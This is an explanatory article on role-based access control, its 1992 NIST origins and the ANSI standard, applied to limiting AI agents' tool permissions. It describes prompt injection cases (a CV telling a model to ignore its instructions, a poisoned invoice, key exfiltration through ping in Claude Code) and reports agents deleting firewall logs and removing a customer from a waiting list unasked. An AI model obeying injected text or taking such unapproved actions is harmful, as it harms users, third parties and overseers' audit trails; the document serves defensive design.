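# Role-based access control and its use for AI agent permissions

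## Basic terms of access control and AI agents

Role-based access control (RBAC) is a model for deciding who may do what in a computer system. An organisation grants permissions to roles, which are named job functions such as ward nurse or payroll clerk, and people get permissions only through the roles they hold. When a payroll clerk moves to another department, an administrator replaces the clerk's old role with a new one instead of changing permissions one by one. Many organisations now also run AI agents on the systems their staff use. An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, so it needs permissions too. The designers of RBAC had human staff in mind, so it is an open question how well roles can limit what an agent does.

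### Access decisions

In an access decision, a subject requests an operation on an object, and the system allows or refuses the request according to a policy. The subject may be a person or a program running on a person's behalf. When a clerk opens an invoice, the clerk's account is the subject, reading is the operation and the invoice is the object. A permission is approval to perform a given operation on a given object, so permission to read the invoice does not include permission to change it.

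A system first establishes who is making a request (authentication), then applies its policy to decide whether to allow it (authorisation). *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) separates the two because they fail in different ways: an agent can present a valid credential and still lack authority for the action it is attempting. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) makes a similar point about people. It divides security violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification, and unauthorised denial of use, and notes that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user of the computer. That description also fits an agent that does damage while logged in to its own account.

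Access control policies differ in who sets them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines two classic arrangements in its glossary entries *discretionary access control (DAC)* and *mandatory access control (MAC)*. Under discretionary access control, the owner of an object decides who can access it, and someone given access may be able to pass it on. For example, a manager who owns a spreadsheet might share it with a colleague, who then shares it with a third person. Under mandatory access control, a central authority decides, and owners cannot override it. The system compares a label recording how sensitive the information is with the clearance of the person requesting it. In NIST's military example, the owner of a top-secret document cannot decide who has top-secret clearance or downgrade the document to secret.

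Neither discretionary access nor sensitivity labels fit the division of work in an ordinary office very well. With discretionary access, a clerk who can read supplier records may be able to give that access to anyone, whatever the other person's job. Labels sort information by sensitivity, but most offices want different people to draft and approve a payment, even though both tasks involve the same record at the same sensitivity. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the example of an airline where a reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the agent can supply, while a boarding agent may also print the full passenger list for a flight. The airline might withhold the list from reservation agents so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management. The permissions in this example depend on the job, and RBAC makes this the general rule.

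### Least privilege and complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder also listed eight design principles for protection mechanisms, two of which recur in almost all writing about permissions for AI agents. One is least privilege, the principle that every user and program should have only the permissions its job requires. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also helps investigators after something has gone wrong, because if few programs hold a given permission, they have few programs to examine.

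Complete mediation is the principle that the system must check every access to every object. This rules out the common shortcut of checking once and remembering the answer to save time. Saltzer and Schroeder advised scepticism about such proposals because the remembered answer will be wrong if someone changes the subject's authority in the meantime. The principle also requires a foolproof way of identifying where each request came from. This is hard with agents because the person who wants something done, the model that picks the action and the account that performs it can all be different.

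A third principle on the list, which the other two build on, is that access should require explicit permission, so the system refuses any request that no rule allows. A mistake in such a system tends to block someone's legitimate work, and that person complains, whereas a mistake in a system that allows anything not forbidden may go unnoticed for a long time.

### How an AI agent acts

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as AI models that call tools in a loop on behalf of a person. A tool is a function that reads or changes something outside the model, such as a database query or a command to send a message. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a file. The agent calls one tool to search the emails, another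 to retrieve the messages and a third to write the file. The model works out this sequence from the request and what each tool returns, without anyone having programmed it in advance.

Agents and tools need a common format to communicate. A widely used one is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open-source standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented it as a replacement for the custom code developers had been writing for each new data source. Use has grown quickly. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026. The project's announcement of its July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits.

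Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification's section on tools, describes how an agent calls a tool. Suppose someone in an accounts office asks an agent whether the amount on invoice 1042 is correct. The agent's software, called the client in the specification, has already fetched a list of tools from a server. The list gives each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the arguments the tool accepts. The client adds these descriptions to the model's input along with the question. The model then produces structured text that names a tool, say `read_invoice`, and an argument, 1042. The client sends this call to the server, which retrieves and returns the invoice, and the client adds the invoice to the model's input. The model then produces either another call or an answer for the user.

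Throughout this exchange the model only produces text. Other programs carry out the action, so one of them can check the call first and refuse it. A program that does this is an enforcement point. The specification requires servers to implement access controls but does not prescribe which kind, so an organisation can use roles. It also allows a server to vary the list of tools according to the credentials sent with a request, so the server could omit the payment approval tool for an agent without permission to approve payments. Each call still needs to be checked when tools are hidden, because a model can produce the name of a tool that is not on its list.

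Everything a tool returns goes back into the model's input, so outsiders can influence the model by placing text where a tool will retrieve it. Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that makes the agent follow an attacker's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, gives the example of a recruitment system that asks a model to score job applicants' CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may do so. The candidate needs no access to the system beyond the ability to submit a CV.

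The problem is harder to prevent than SQL injection, the attack David C's title compares it with. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the text so far, which includes both the operator's instructions and the candidate's CV. Developers can mark outside material as data, or train a model to give priority to its operator's instructions, but David C expects such measures to make attacks less likely without ever stopping them completely.

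### Why permissions limit the harm

An operator can instruct an agent not to edit suppliers' bank details, and a developer can train the model to refuse. Both are worth doing, but Christodorescu and colleagues argue that training a model never to do something gives only a statistical guarantee, which holds with some probability that depends on the input. If a model acting as gatekeeper refuses 99% of unauthorised requests, an attacker can keep searching for inputs that fall in the remaining 1%. A permission check in ordinary software does not depend on how persuasive the input is. If the agent's account has no permission to edit bank details, the server refuses the call, whether it resulted from an attack, a misunderstanding or a bad plan.

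David C measures the possible impact of prompt injection by the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, likewise ties an agent's risk to its privileges. In one of its scenarios, an agent that installs software patches has broad write access to company devices. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting records that might have exposed the employee. The request contains no technical trick. The agent did not need permission to delete firewall logs in order to install patches, and without that permission it could not have deleted them.

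An AI agent can also cause harm without an attacker. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted a news report about an AI assistant that was booking gym classes for its user. The assistant made changes in the gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved the removal, and the assistant could not reverse it. More careful instructions might have helped, but a booking system that blocked one customer's account from changing another customer's place would have prevented the removal whatever the instructions were.

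Christodorescu and colleagues analysed eleven real attacks on agents and judged that six violated least privilege. They chose the cases to illustrate different weaknesses, so the proportion does not estimate how common the fault is. All eleven violated another principle, secure information flow, which concerns where data may travel after someone has legitimately read it. Permissions alone cannot prevent every leak, because an agent that may read confidential files and send messages can leak the files without exceeding either permission.

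A permission can also allow more than its name suggests. One of the eleven attacks targeted Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The agent asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown internet addresses, but it ran `ping`, which tests whether another computer responds, without asking. An attacker hid instructions in a code file that led the agent to read secret keys from the user's machine and ping an address containing them. Looking up that address sent the keys to a server the attacker controlled. Whoever listed `ping` as safe had presumably considered the command's purpose but not everything a caller can put in its arguments.

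The limit holds only while the checks happen. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, a customer support agent receives broad access when it starts up and relies on stored access decisions from then on. An attacker who compromises a scheduling component connected to the agent can use account-management functions that should have required a fresh check for each request. Complete mediation rules out this reliance on stored decisions.

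### An example: the accounts office

An invented example will help compare ways of limiting an agent. An accounts office pays suppliers and gives agents access to its systems through seven tools. `read_invoice` returns an invoice, `read_supplier` returns the office's record of a supplier, and `read_ledger` returns entries from the accounts. `create_payment` prepares a payment, which does not go out until somebody uses `approve_payment`. `edit_bank_details` changes the account into which the office pays a supplier, and `send_email` sends a message. The office has defined five roles.

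| Role | Tools it may call |
|---|---|
| Invoice Reader | `read_invoice`, `read_supplier` |
| Payment Preparer | `create_payment`, plus both tools of Invoice Reader |
| Payment Approver | `read_invoice`, `read_ledger`, `approve_payment` |
| Supplier Editor | `read_supplier`, `edit_bank_details` |
| Correspondent | `send_email` |

Payment Preparer inherits from Invoice Reader, so it has all of that role's permissions plus one of its own. The other roles are not linked by inheritance, although some of their tools overlap. The office can assign any of the five roles to a staff member or to an agent's account.

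Suppose a criminal sends the office an invoice containing a hidden instruction to change a supplier's bank account and pay the bill at once. The theft requires `edit_bank_details`, `create_payment` and `approve_payment`, and no role has more than one of these permissions. If the instruction fools an agent that holds only Invoice Reader, the worst the agent can do is give its user a misleading answer. If the office has also made the agent a Correspondent, perhaps so that it can reply to suppliers' questions, it can email supplier records to the criminal. If the office has given it all five roles to simplify setup, it can carry out the whole theft by itself.

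## The 1992 NIST paper and its rules

Offices had tied computer permissions to jobs for years before anyone defined a role in general terms. Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992), two NIST researchers, did so in *Role-Based Access Controls*, written for a security conference in Baltimore that October. They argued that the usual thinking about access control was wrong for most organisations, and stated in three short formulas what a role-based system must check.

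### Military secrecy and office work

The usual thinking about access control came from the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria (TCSEC), a US Department of Defense standard published in December 1983. TCSEC specified mandatory and discretionary access control, and its main purpose was to stop unauthorised people from seeing classified information. Mandatory control, which uses clearances and labels, suited military systems that held secrets at several levels, but few other systems used it. Companies and civilian agencies were left with discretionary control, which people had come to regard as technically correct for them.

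Ferraiolo and Kuhn thought that this misjudged what such organisations need to protect. Companies have secrets, such as personnel files and product plans, but many companies and agencies care more about integrity, which here means that only authorised users change data, and only in authorised ways. Integrity matters most in work like funds transfer, clinical medicine and air traffic control, where a wrong entry can do more damage than a leaked one. While military policy governs who can read what information, Ferraiolo and Kuhn wanted a system to control "who can perform what acts on what information".

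They also objected to the idea of ownership behind discretionary control. Letting users share the files they control makes sense if they own the files, but in most organisations the data belong to the employer. A hospital can let a doctor prescribe medicine without wanting the doctor to be able to pass that ability on to a nurse. Laws, professional ethics and the hospital's own rules determine who may prescribe, so an administrator acting for the hospital should control the permission. Ferraiolo and Kuhn expected a continued need for discretionary control, but they objected to using it as the main method.

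Some evidence supports their description of how organisations work. *Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) summarises a NIST study of 28 organisations, many of which already based access decisions on people's roles and preferred to control access centrally. Most also regarded their needs as unique and found the available products too inflexible. Ferraiolo also co-wrote the NIST study, so it is not independent support. The study recorded what organisations wanted but did not test whether roles reduced their losses.

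Ferraiolo and Kuhn called RBAC a form of mandatory access control because users cannot pass their permissions on. Sandhu and colleagues replied that the classification depends on how an organisation sets RBAC up. If ordinary users can decide who joins a role or which permissions it carries, the system is discretionary. In the accounts office, for example, the Payment Approver role would give little protection if any approver could add a colleague or an agent to it.

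### Transactions

The 1992 paper attaches roles to transactions. A transaction is a program, or part of one, bound to the data it may access. "Read savings file" is a transaction, but "read" alone is not, because it specifies no data.

A bank example shows why Ferraiolo and Kuhn wanted this unit. A teller recording a deposit needs to read and write certain fields of the savings file and a transaction log. An accounting supervisor correcting mistakes needs exactly the same access to the same files. A system that grants only read and write access therefore cannot let the teller make deposits without also letting the teller make corrections. The two jobs differ in the program each person runs and the values it writes to the log, so the bank can separate them by authorising tellers to run the deposit program and supervisors to run the correction program.

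*Role-based Access Control* (Sandhu, 1998) makes the same point about crediting and debiting an account. Both operations read and write the file that stores the balance, yet an organisation should be able to grant one without the other.

This approach relies on the programs for part of the protection. The system checks whether a role may run the deposit program, but not each piece of data that the program then reads or changes. The programmer decided that access when writing the program. If the program accepts a negative deposit, a teller can take money out of an account without breaking any rule about roles. Ferraiolo and Kuhn therefore expected organisations to certify transactions before trusting them. An agent's tool is much like a transaction in this respect.

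### The three rules

In Ferraiolo and Kuhn's notation, *s* is a subject (a user or a program acting for one), *r* is a role and *t* is a transaction.

- AR(*s*) is the active role of *s*, meaning the one it is using now.
- RA(*s*) is the set of roles that *s* is authorised to use.
- TA(*r*) is the set of transactions that role *r* is authorised to perform.
- exec(*s*, *t*) is true if *s* can execute *t* at the current time, and false otherwise.

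The rules use these terms and some standard symbols. ∀ means "for every", ⇒ means "implies", ⊆ means "is contained in", ∈ means "is a member of", and ∅ is the empty set.

1. **Role assignment:** ∀*s*, *t*: exec(*s*, *t*) ⇒ AR(*s*) ≠ ∅. A subject can execute a transaction only if it has an active role. Logging in does not count as a transaction, since a user has to log in before taking up a role.
2. **Role authorisation:** ∀*s*: AR(*s*) ⊆ RA(*s*). A subject's active role must be among its authorised roles.
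3. **Transaction authorisation:** ∀*s*, *t*: exec(*s*, *t*) ⇒ *t* ∈ TA(AR(*s*)). A subject can execute a transaction only if its active role is authorised to perform it.

When a subject executes a transaction, role assignment requires it to have an active role, role authorisation requires that role to be one of its authorised roles, and transaction authorisation requires the transaction to be one that the role may perform. Every action on the system therefore depends on two earlier decisions, one to give the user the role and one to give the role the transaction. The rules provide no way to give a user a transaction directly.

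For example, a clerk in the accounts office might have two authorised roles, Invoice Reader and Correspondent, with each tool treated as a transaction. The clerk starts the morning with Invoice Reader active.

| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Call `read_invoice` | Allowed, if the office has set no further limit | Invoice Reader is an authorised role and includes this tool |
| Call `send_email` | Refused | Transaction authorisation: the active role does not include this tool |
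| Switch to Payment Approver in order to call `approve_payment` | Refused | Role authorisation: Payment Approver is not one of the clerk's roles |

The clerk can send the refused email after switching to the Correspondent role, but only an administrator can make the clerk a Payment Approver. If the account belonged to an AI agent and the model could choose the active role, refusing `send_email` would be weak protection, because someone could hide an instruction in an invoice telling the model to switch roles and then send the email.

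### Further restrictions and the optional fourth rule

The rules about executing a transaction use "only if" rather than "if". They set conditions that must be met before a transaction can run but don't require the system to run it, so a system that refused every request would satisfy all three rules.

Ferraiolo and Kuhn chose this form so that organisations could add restrictions. They give the example of a trainee supervisor who holds the Supervisor role but may use only some of its transactions. The accounts office could similarly let Payment Preparers create payments only up to a certain amount. If the rule used "if and only if", anyone with the role active could create a payment of any size, and the limit would contradict the rule. The formulas allow such limits but do not express them, so the office would have to write and check the limit in some other way.

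The paper also offers an optional fourth rule for organisations that want the system to check access to data as well as access to programs. For this purpose a transaction means only the program, without any data bound to it:

∀*s*, *t*, *o*: exec(*s*, *t*) ⇒ access(AR(*s*), *t*, *o*, *x*)

Here *o* is an object, such as a file, and *x* is a mode of access, such as read, write or append. The function access(*r*, *t*, *o*, *x*) records whether someone in role *r* may use program *t* to access object *o* in mode *x*. In a hospital, doctors could read and write the prescription file while pharmacists could only read it. The formula is looser than the others because it does not specify where *x* comes from and, taken literally, covers every object on the system. It is evidently meant to cover only the objects that the program tries to use.

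Ferraiolo and Kuhn thought the extra rule might help with confidentiality but were lukewarm about using it for integrity. Deciding whether a program has changed data properly can be as complicated as the program itself, so in practice someone has to certify the program anyway. Checking the program's access to data a second time is a useful precaution against mistakes, but it could slow the system considerably for limited benefit. They concluded that the rule would suit some applications and not others.

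### Administering roles

Much of RBAC's appeal in 1992 was that it promised to save administrators work. Ferraiolo and Kuhn observed that the transactions a job involves change slowly, while the people doing the job come and go. Once an administrator has set up the roles, most of the remaining work is adding and removing members. They called a role-based policy "the only logical choice" for an organisation with high staff turnover, but the paper doesn't support a claim that strong, since they compared no costs.

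One role can also include another. In the paper's hospital example, Intern includes all the transactions of Healer, and Doctor includes all those of Intern, so a Doctor can perform the transactions of all three roles. In the accounts office, Payment Preparer likewise includes the permissions of Invoice Reader. This saves the administrator from listing the same permissions under several roles, but a transaction added to Healer also goes to every Intern and Doctor, even if the administrator was thinking only of Healers.

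The TCSEC applied least privilege only to system administrators, and Ferraiolo and Kuhn wanted to extend it to everyone. They describe three steps: identify the user's job, work out the smallest set of privileges it requires, and confine the user to that set. They wrote that an organisation could do this easily with RBAC. RBAC does make the last step easy, because the system confines people to whatever their roles contain, but it doesn't help with working out the smallest set. Sandhu and colleagues were more careful, and noted that a security officer can configure roles in a way that violates least privilege. For example, an accounts office with a single role containing all seven tools would still obey all three rules.

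### What came before 1992

Ferraiolo and Kuhn acknowledged that others had used roles before them. They cited a database system by R. W. Baldwin that used roles to control access, and work by Nash and Poland on role-based control of the cryptographic devices that banks use. They also cited FIPS 140-1, a proposed federal standard for cryptographic equipment that would require support for roles. Different organisations had developed these systems separately, without an agreed definition.

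Sandhu traces the practice back further, to the shared online systems of the early 1970s. Many mainframe products later had an operator role that could use every resource but not change permissions, a security officer role that could change permissions but not use the resources, and an auditor role that could read the records of people's actions. In an exchange about the eventual standard, Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu (2007), in *RBAC Standard Rationale*, agreed that some notion of roles was at least a decade older than the research papers under discussion. They described their own contribution as formalising RBAC and adding features such as hierarchies and constraints.

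The 1992 paper draws most heavily on a model that David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney presented in April 1987. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, on a meeting held that October, Clark and Wilson suggested that security research had favoured confidentiality because the defence establishment needed it, and had neglected the integrity that commercial users needed. They proposed to protect integrity with separation of duties, an audit trail and well-formed transactions, in which users change data only through approved programs.

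Ferraiolo and Kuhn took their concern with integrity and their idea of a transaction largely from Clark and Wilson. Clark and Wilson's system checks a list of triples, each joining a user, a program and the data the user may change with it. In a firm with 200 tellers, every teller needs a set of triples. Ferraiolo and Kuhn put a role between the people and the programs, so that the firm can describe a teller's work once and then list the tellers. They pointed out that their version includes the older one as a special case. An administrator who uses the fourth rule and gives every subject a separate role grants access person by person, as Clark and Wilson did.

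### From the paper to a proposed standard

IBM, Sybase, Secure Computing and Siemens were developing products based on the 1992 model from 1994, according to *Role Based Access Control (RBAC) and Role Based Security*, a history and guide on NIST's website. At a conference in New Orleans in December 1995, Ferraiolo, Cugini and Kuhn (1995) presented an extended version of the model that defined several forms of separation of duty, the rule that no one person may perform every step of a sensitive process.

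By 1996, "RBAC" could mean almost anything from a simple list of job titles to an elaborate set of rules. Sandhu and colleagues addressed this that year by describing a family of four models. RBAC₀ is the minimum for a system to count as role-based. RBAC₁ adds hierarchies to RBAC₀, so that one role can inherit another's permissions. RBAC₂ instead adds constraints to RBAC₀, such as a rule that no one may hold both of two particular roles. RBAC₃ includes both hierarchies and constraints. Buyers could use these models to ask how much of RBAC a product supported.

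The base model differs from the 1992 paper in ways that later work kept. Permissions take the place of transactions, and the authors leave open what a permission is, because a database and an accounting program protect different kinds of things. A permission could cover one field of one record or a whole network. The model also adds sessions. In a session a user can have several roles active at once, where Ferraiolo and Kuhn's definition speaks of "the active role". The permissions available in a session *s* are the union of those belonging to its active roles:

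permissions(*s*) = ⋃ { *p* | (*p*, *r*) ∈ PA }, taken over every role *r* active in *s*

PA is the list that pairs permissions with roles. Permissions from active roles combine, so a clerk with both Invoice Reader and Correspondent active can email a supplier's record to a stranger, which neither role allows by itself. Users of the base model can avoid this by keeping powerful roles switched off until they need them, but the model doesn't require them to.

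Sandhu and colleagues also explained how a role differs from a group, which many systems already had. A group is usually just a list of users, whereas a role also records what those users may do. On a Unix computer, an administrator can look up a group's members in two files, but finding everything the group can access generally means searching the whole file system. They suggested that a role's members and permissions should be about equally easy to find, and that only a few people should control them. They also warned that RBAC does not control the sequence of steps in a process, such as those that turn a purchase request into an order.

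The 1996 article assumes for simplicity that a user is a human being, but notes that the concept could extend to "intelligent autonomous agents such as robots". Sandhu's 1998 version of the passage adds software agents to the list. Neither version explains what would change if the concept were extended this way.

Sandhu, Ferraiolo and Kuhn (2000) combined the two lines of work in a unified model, which they proposed at a workshop in Berlin in July 2000. They wrote that the lack of a standard had caused uncertainty about what RBAC was and what it was good for. Their model has four levels, each adding one requirement to the level before. Flat RBAC has users, roles and permissions, hierarchical RBAC adds inheritance, and constrained RBAC adds constraints. Symmetric RBAC adds the ability to look up which roles hold a permission about as easily as which users hold a role, much as the 1996 article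 had recommended. Sandhu and his colleagues left out features on which they saw no consensus.

Trent Jaeger and Jonathon Tidswell disputed the proposal at the same workshop in a two-page paper, *Rebuttal to the NIST RBAC model proposal*, which the computer science bibliography dblp (2000) lists directly after it in the same session. O'Connor and Loomis (2010), in *2010 Economic Analysis of Role-Based Access Control*, report that the proposal's authors revised it in 2001 in response to comments. A US standards body adopted the revised version in February 2004.

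### Estimates of the economic benefit

NIST twice commissioned the research institute RTI to estimate what RBAC was worth to the US economy and how much of that was due to NIST. For the earlier study, *The Economic Impact of Role-Based Access Control* (2002), Gallaher, O'Connor and Kropp interviewed software developers, surveyed organisations online and examined one insurance company in detail. They estimated that RBAC would bring a net benefit of $671 million by 2006, discounted to its value in 2000. They attributed $295 million of this to NIST, with a range from $186 million to $427 million depending on how quickly organisations adopted RBAC. The estimates were mostly forecasts, with costs exceeding benefits in every year up to 2001.

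In a 2010 study covering 1992 to 2009, O'Connor and Loomis surveyed managers of access control systems. The managers' organisations employed about 2 million people, or 4.5% of the staff of US organisations with more than 500 employees. O'Connor and Loomis estimated that RBAC had saved about $11 billion before costs and $6 billion after them, in 2009 dollars. NIST's share was $1.1 billion, or $835 million when discounted to 2000. The discounted figure is better to compare with the earlier $295 million, although the two studies used dollars of different years.

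Both studies calculated NIST's share by assuming that, without NIST, RBAC would have arrived a year later and software companies would have spent more on developing it. The one-year delay came from interviews for the 2002 study, and the 2010 study used it again. This delay accounts for almost all of the $1.1 billion. If every year's benefit arrives a year late and the count still stops in 2009, the total falls by the benefit for 2009, which O'Connor and Loomis put at $1,104 million. If they had stopped counting in 2008, the same method would have given NIST about $860 million. The total for RBAC is based on a survey of organisations that used it, but NIST's share depends heavily on one estimate of the delay.

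The savings were in working time. O'Connor and Loomis estimated a benefit of $1.4 million a year for an imaginary financial firm with 10,000 employees. About $1.1 million of it came from easier maintenance and review of access policies, and most of the rest from new staff waiting less time for access. Organisations spent an average of $241 per employee to introduce roles. Of that, $202 paid for staff to design policies and match people and permissions to roles, which Ferraiolo and Kuhn had expected to be easy.

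Neither total includes the value of preventing security breaches. Most of the companies interviewed for the 2002 study expected RBAC to make violations rarer and less severe, but the researchers could not measure the effect because the information was too sensitive. The studies are good evidence that roles can make permissions cheaper to manage, but they provide little evidence of how much harm roles prevent.

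Adoption was also uneven. O'Connor and Loomis estimated that large organisations used roles to manage at least some permissions for 41% of their staff in 2009, up from 13% in 2004. Of the organisations surveyed, 56% used roles as the main form of control in their personnel systems and 50% in their accounting systems, but only 20% in web services. Respondents said that roles did not suit some combinations of users, systems and workflows, and that many older systems could not divide permissions finely enough to match roles.

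## What the RBAC standard specifies

The revised NIST proposal became ANSI INCITS 359-2004, which the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) approved on 3 February 2004. INCITS is the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards, whose members then included NIST and companies such as Apple, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle. NIST had begun the work so that vendors and their customers would have a common vocabulary and a minimum set of features. The standard is voluntary.

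### Structure and present status

The standard consists of a reference model and a functional specification. The reference model defines the parts of an RBAC system, such as users and roles, and the relations between them. The functional specification specifies the operations a product must support, such as adding a user or checking a request. It uses a version of Z, a mathematical notation for describing software.

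Both parts have the same four components. Every conforming product must include core RBAC. The other three are optional, and a vendor can offer any of them without the others. They are role hierarchies and two components for separation of duty, which limit the roles that one user may hold or activate together.

The 2000 proposal had arranged these features in levels, so a product had to support hierarchies before it could count as supporting constraints. Li, Byun and Bertino (2007), in *A Critique of the ANSI Standard on Role Based Access Control*, trace the change to Jaeger and Tidswell, who had argued that most levels were independent of one another. Jaeger and Tidswell also suggested that the standard cover how organisations administer RBAC, but the committee did not adopt this suggestion.

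The standard is still current, although some web pages suggest otherwise. GlobalSpec's catalogue marks the 2012 edition as inactive, and one page of ANSI's online store labels it historical. NIST's *Role Based Access Control RBAC*, a web page on the history of the model, has a notice that the project is archived.

The confusion comes mostly from labels. ANSI's procedures call for each standard to be periodically reaffirmed, revised or withdrawn, and a reaffirmed text gets a new label but keeps its wording. ANSI's *Requirements for the Implementation and Interoperability of Role Based Access Control* (2011), a companion standard, refers to the 2004 text with the label R2009. A revised edition, INCITS 359-2012, followed on 29 May 2012. The "historical" page in the store is for that edition with its 2017 label. The store's current entry is INCITS 359-2012 (R2022), marked "Most recent", and ANSI's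 *Role Based Access Control (RBAC), INCITS 359* confirms that the R stands for a reaffirmation. NIST's notice applies to its own research project. INCITS also reaffirmed the companion standard in 2026, so the committee has not abandoned the subject.

Kuhn, Coyne and Weil explained in *Adding Attributes to Role-Based Access Control* (2010) that the revision was meant to make the standard useful in more settings, particularly applications spread over several systems. The 2012 edition kept the division into a model and a specification. The only constraints it covers are those a system can check from its own records of roles, namely separation of duty and numerical limits, such as allowing a bank branch only one manager. A separate standard, INCITS 494, covers conditions that depend on outside information.

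### Core RBAC

In the 2004 text, core RBAC has five kinds of element: users, roles, operations, objects and permissions. An operation is a program that does something for the user when it runs. Objects include files, database records and printers, and one permission can cover several of them. In the accounts office, `read_invoice` amounts to permission to run a read operation on invoices. The operations and objects depend on the system, so an office can treat an agent's tools as operations without changing the model.

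Two relations connect these elements:

- UA ⊆ USERS × ROLES is the user assignment, a set of pairs that each join a user to a role.
- PA ⊆ PRMS × ROLES is the permission assignment, a set of pairs that each join a permission to a role.

Both relations are many-to-many. A user can have several roles and a role can have several users, and the same is true of permissions and roles. As in the 1992 rules, no relation joins a user directly to a permission.

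*A Role-Based Access Control Model and Reference Implementation Within a Corporate Intranet* (Ferraiolo, Barkley and Kuhn, 1999) uses arithmetic to explain why roles save work. If |U| people in a job all need the same |P| permissions, granting them directly takes |U| × |P| entries, while using a role takes |U| + |P|. Ten clerks who each need the three permissions of a Payment Preparer require 30 direct entries, or 13 with a role. The saving depends on people sharing the role. An organisation that creates a separate role for every agent needs one more entry per agent than with direct grants, though it may still want roles for other reasons.

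The remaining part of core RBAC is the session, a period of work in which a user has some of their assigned roles switched on. Each session *s* belongs to one user, written session_users(*s*), and has a set of active roles, written session_roles(*s*). Every active role must be one that UA assigns to that user. This is the 1992 role authorisation rule again. The permissions of the active roles combine as in the 1996 model:

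avail_session_perms(*s*) = ⋃ assigned_permissions(*r*), taken over every role *r* in session_roles(*s*)

Here assigned_permissions(*r*) is the set of permissions that PA pairs with role *r*. Suppose a clerk named Ruth has three assigned roles: Invoice Reader, Supplier Editor and Correspondent. After a supplier changes banks, Ruth starts a session with the first two roles active.

- assigned_permissions(Invoice Reader) = {`read_invoice`, `read_supplier`}
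- assigned_permissions(Supplier Editor) = {`read_supplier`, `edit_bank_details`}
- avail_session_perms(*s*) = {`read_invoice`, `read_supplier`, `edit_bank_details`}

The two roles contribute four permissions, but `read_supplier` appears in both, so Ruth has three. She cannot send an email in this session until she activates Correspondent.

Ruth could, however, open a second session with only Correspondent active. Neither session would allow her both to read supplier records and to send email, but she could do both by using the two together, copying a record from one window to the other. The standard's prose includes permissions from all of a user's sessions, while its formula includes only those from one session at a time. An office that relies on sessions to separate an agent's permissions therefore needs to consider whether the agent can run two at once and pass text between them.

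### The functions a conforming system provides

The functional specification divides the functions of an RBAC system into three kinds.

| Kind | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative commands | Create and change users, roles and the links between them | `AssignUser` gives a role to a user |
| System functions | Manage sessions and decide requests | `CheckAccess` decides whether a session may perform an operation on an object |
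| Review functions | Show administrators what they have set up | `AssignedUsers` lists the users assigned to a role |

For each function, the specification states the conditions for a valid call and the changes that result. A call to `AssignUser` is valid if the user and the role exist and the user does not already have the role. The system then adds the pair to UA. These conditions do not restrict who can issue the command, so the office needs its own rule to stop an agent from making itself a Payment Approver.

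`CheckAccess` takes a session, an operation and an object, and returns true if at least one of the session's active roles has the matching permission. The result depends on which roles are active, and another system function, `AddActiveRole`, activates them. In core RBAC, users can activate any role assigned to them that is not already active in their own session, without giving a reason or getting anyone else's approval. A new session starts with a default set of active roles, but the standard does not prescribe which ones, and the user can change them. Sessions therefore support least privilege only if someone chooses a small default set and the user does not activate all their other roles. A clerk may leave those roles inactive out of habit or because of office policy. With an agent, the office would do better to prevent the model from calling `AddActiveRole`.

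Core RBAC requires only two review functions: `AssignedUsers`, which lists the users assigned to a role, and `AssignedRoles`, which lists a user's roles. The functions that list the permissions of a role or a user are optional. The standard's rationale describes a review of role permissions as highly desirable but notes that many well-accepted products could not do it. A conforming product might therefore show an administrator which agents are Payment Preparers but be unable to list what a Payment Preparer may do.

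### Role hierarchies

The hierarchy component lets senior roles acquire the permissions of junior ones. The standard writes *r*₁ ≥ *r*₂ when *r*₁ is senior to *r*₂ or the same role. This relation must be a partial order, which means that *r* ≥ *r* for every role *r*, two different roles cannot each be senior to the other, and seniority is transitive. If Manager is senior to Payment Preparer and Payment Preparer is senior to Invoice Reader, then Manager is senior to Invoice Reader.

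With a hierarchy, a role has authorised permissions as well as assigned ones:

authorized_permissions(*r*) = { *p* | *r* ≥ *r*′ and (*p*, *r*′) ∈ PA }

In words, these are all the permissions assigned to the role itself or to any role below it. In the accounts office, Payment Preparer is senior to Invoice Reader and to no other role. The office has assigned `create_payment` to Payment Preparer, and `read_invoice` and `read_supplier` to Invoice Reader. The authorised permissions of Payment Preparer are therefore:

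{`create_payment`} ∪ {`read_invoice`, `read_supplier`} = {`create_payment`, `read_invoice`, `read_supplier`}

The 2004 text prints the condition backwards, as *r*′ ≥ *r*, though the surrounding prose makes the intended direction clear. Li and colleagues point out the error in a footnote. A programmer who followed the printed formula would give Payment Preparers only `create_payment` and would let every Invoice Reader create payments. Liu and Stoller found other errors and unnecessary complications when they rewrote the specification in *Role-Based Access Control: A Corrected and Simplified Specification*.

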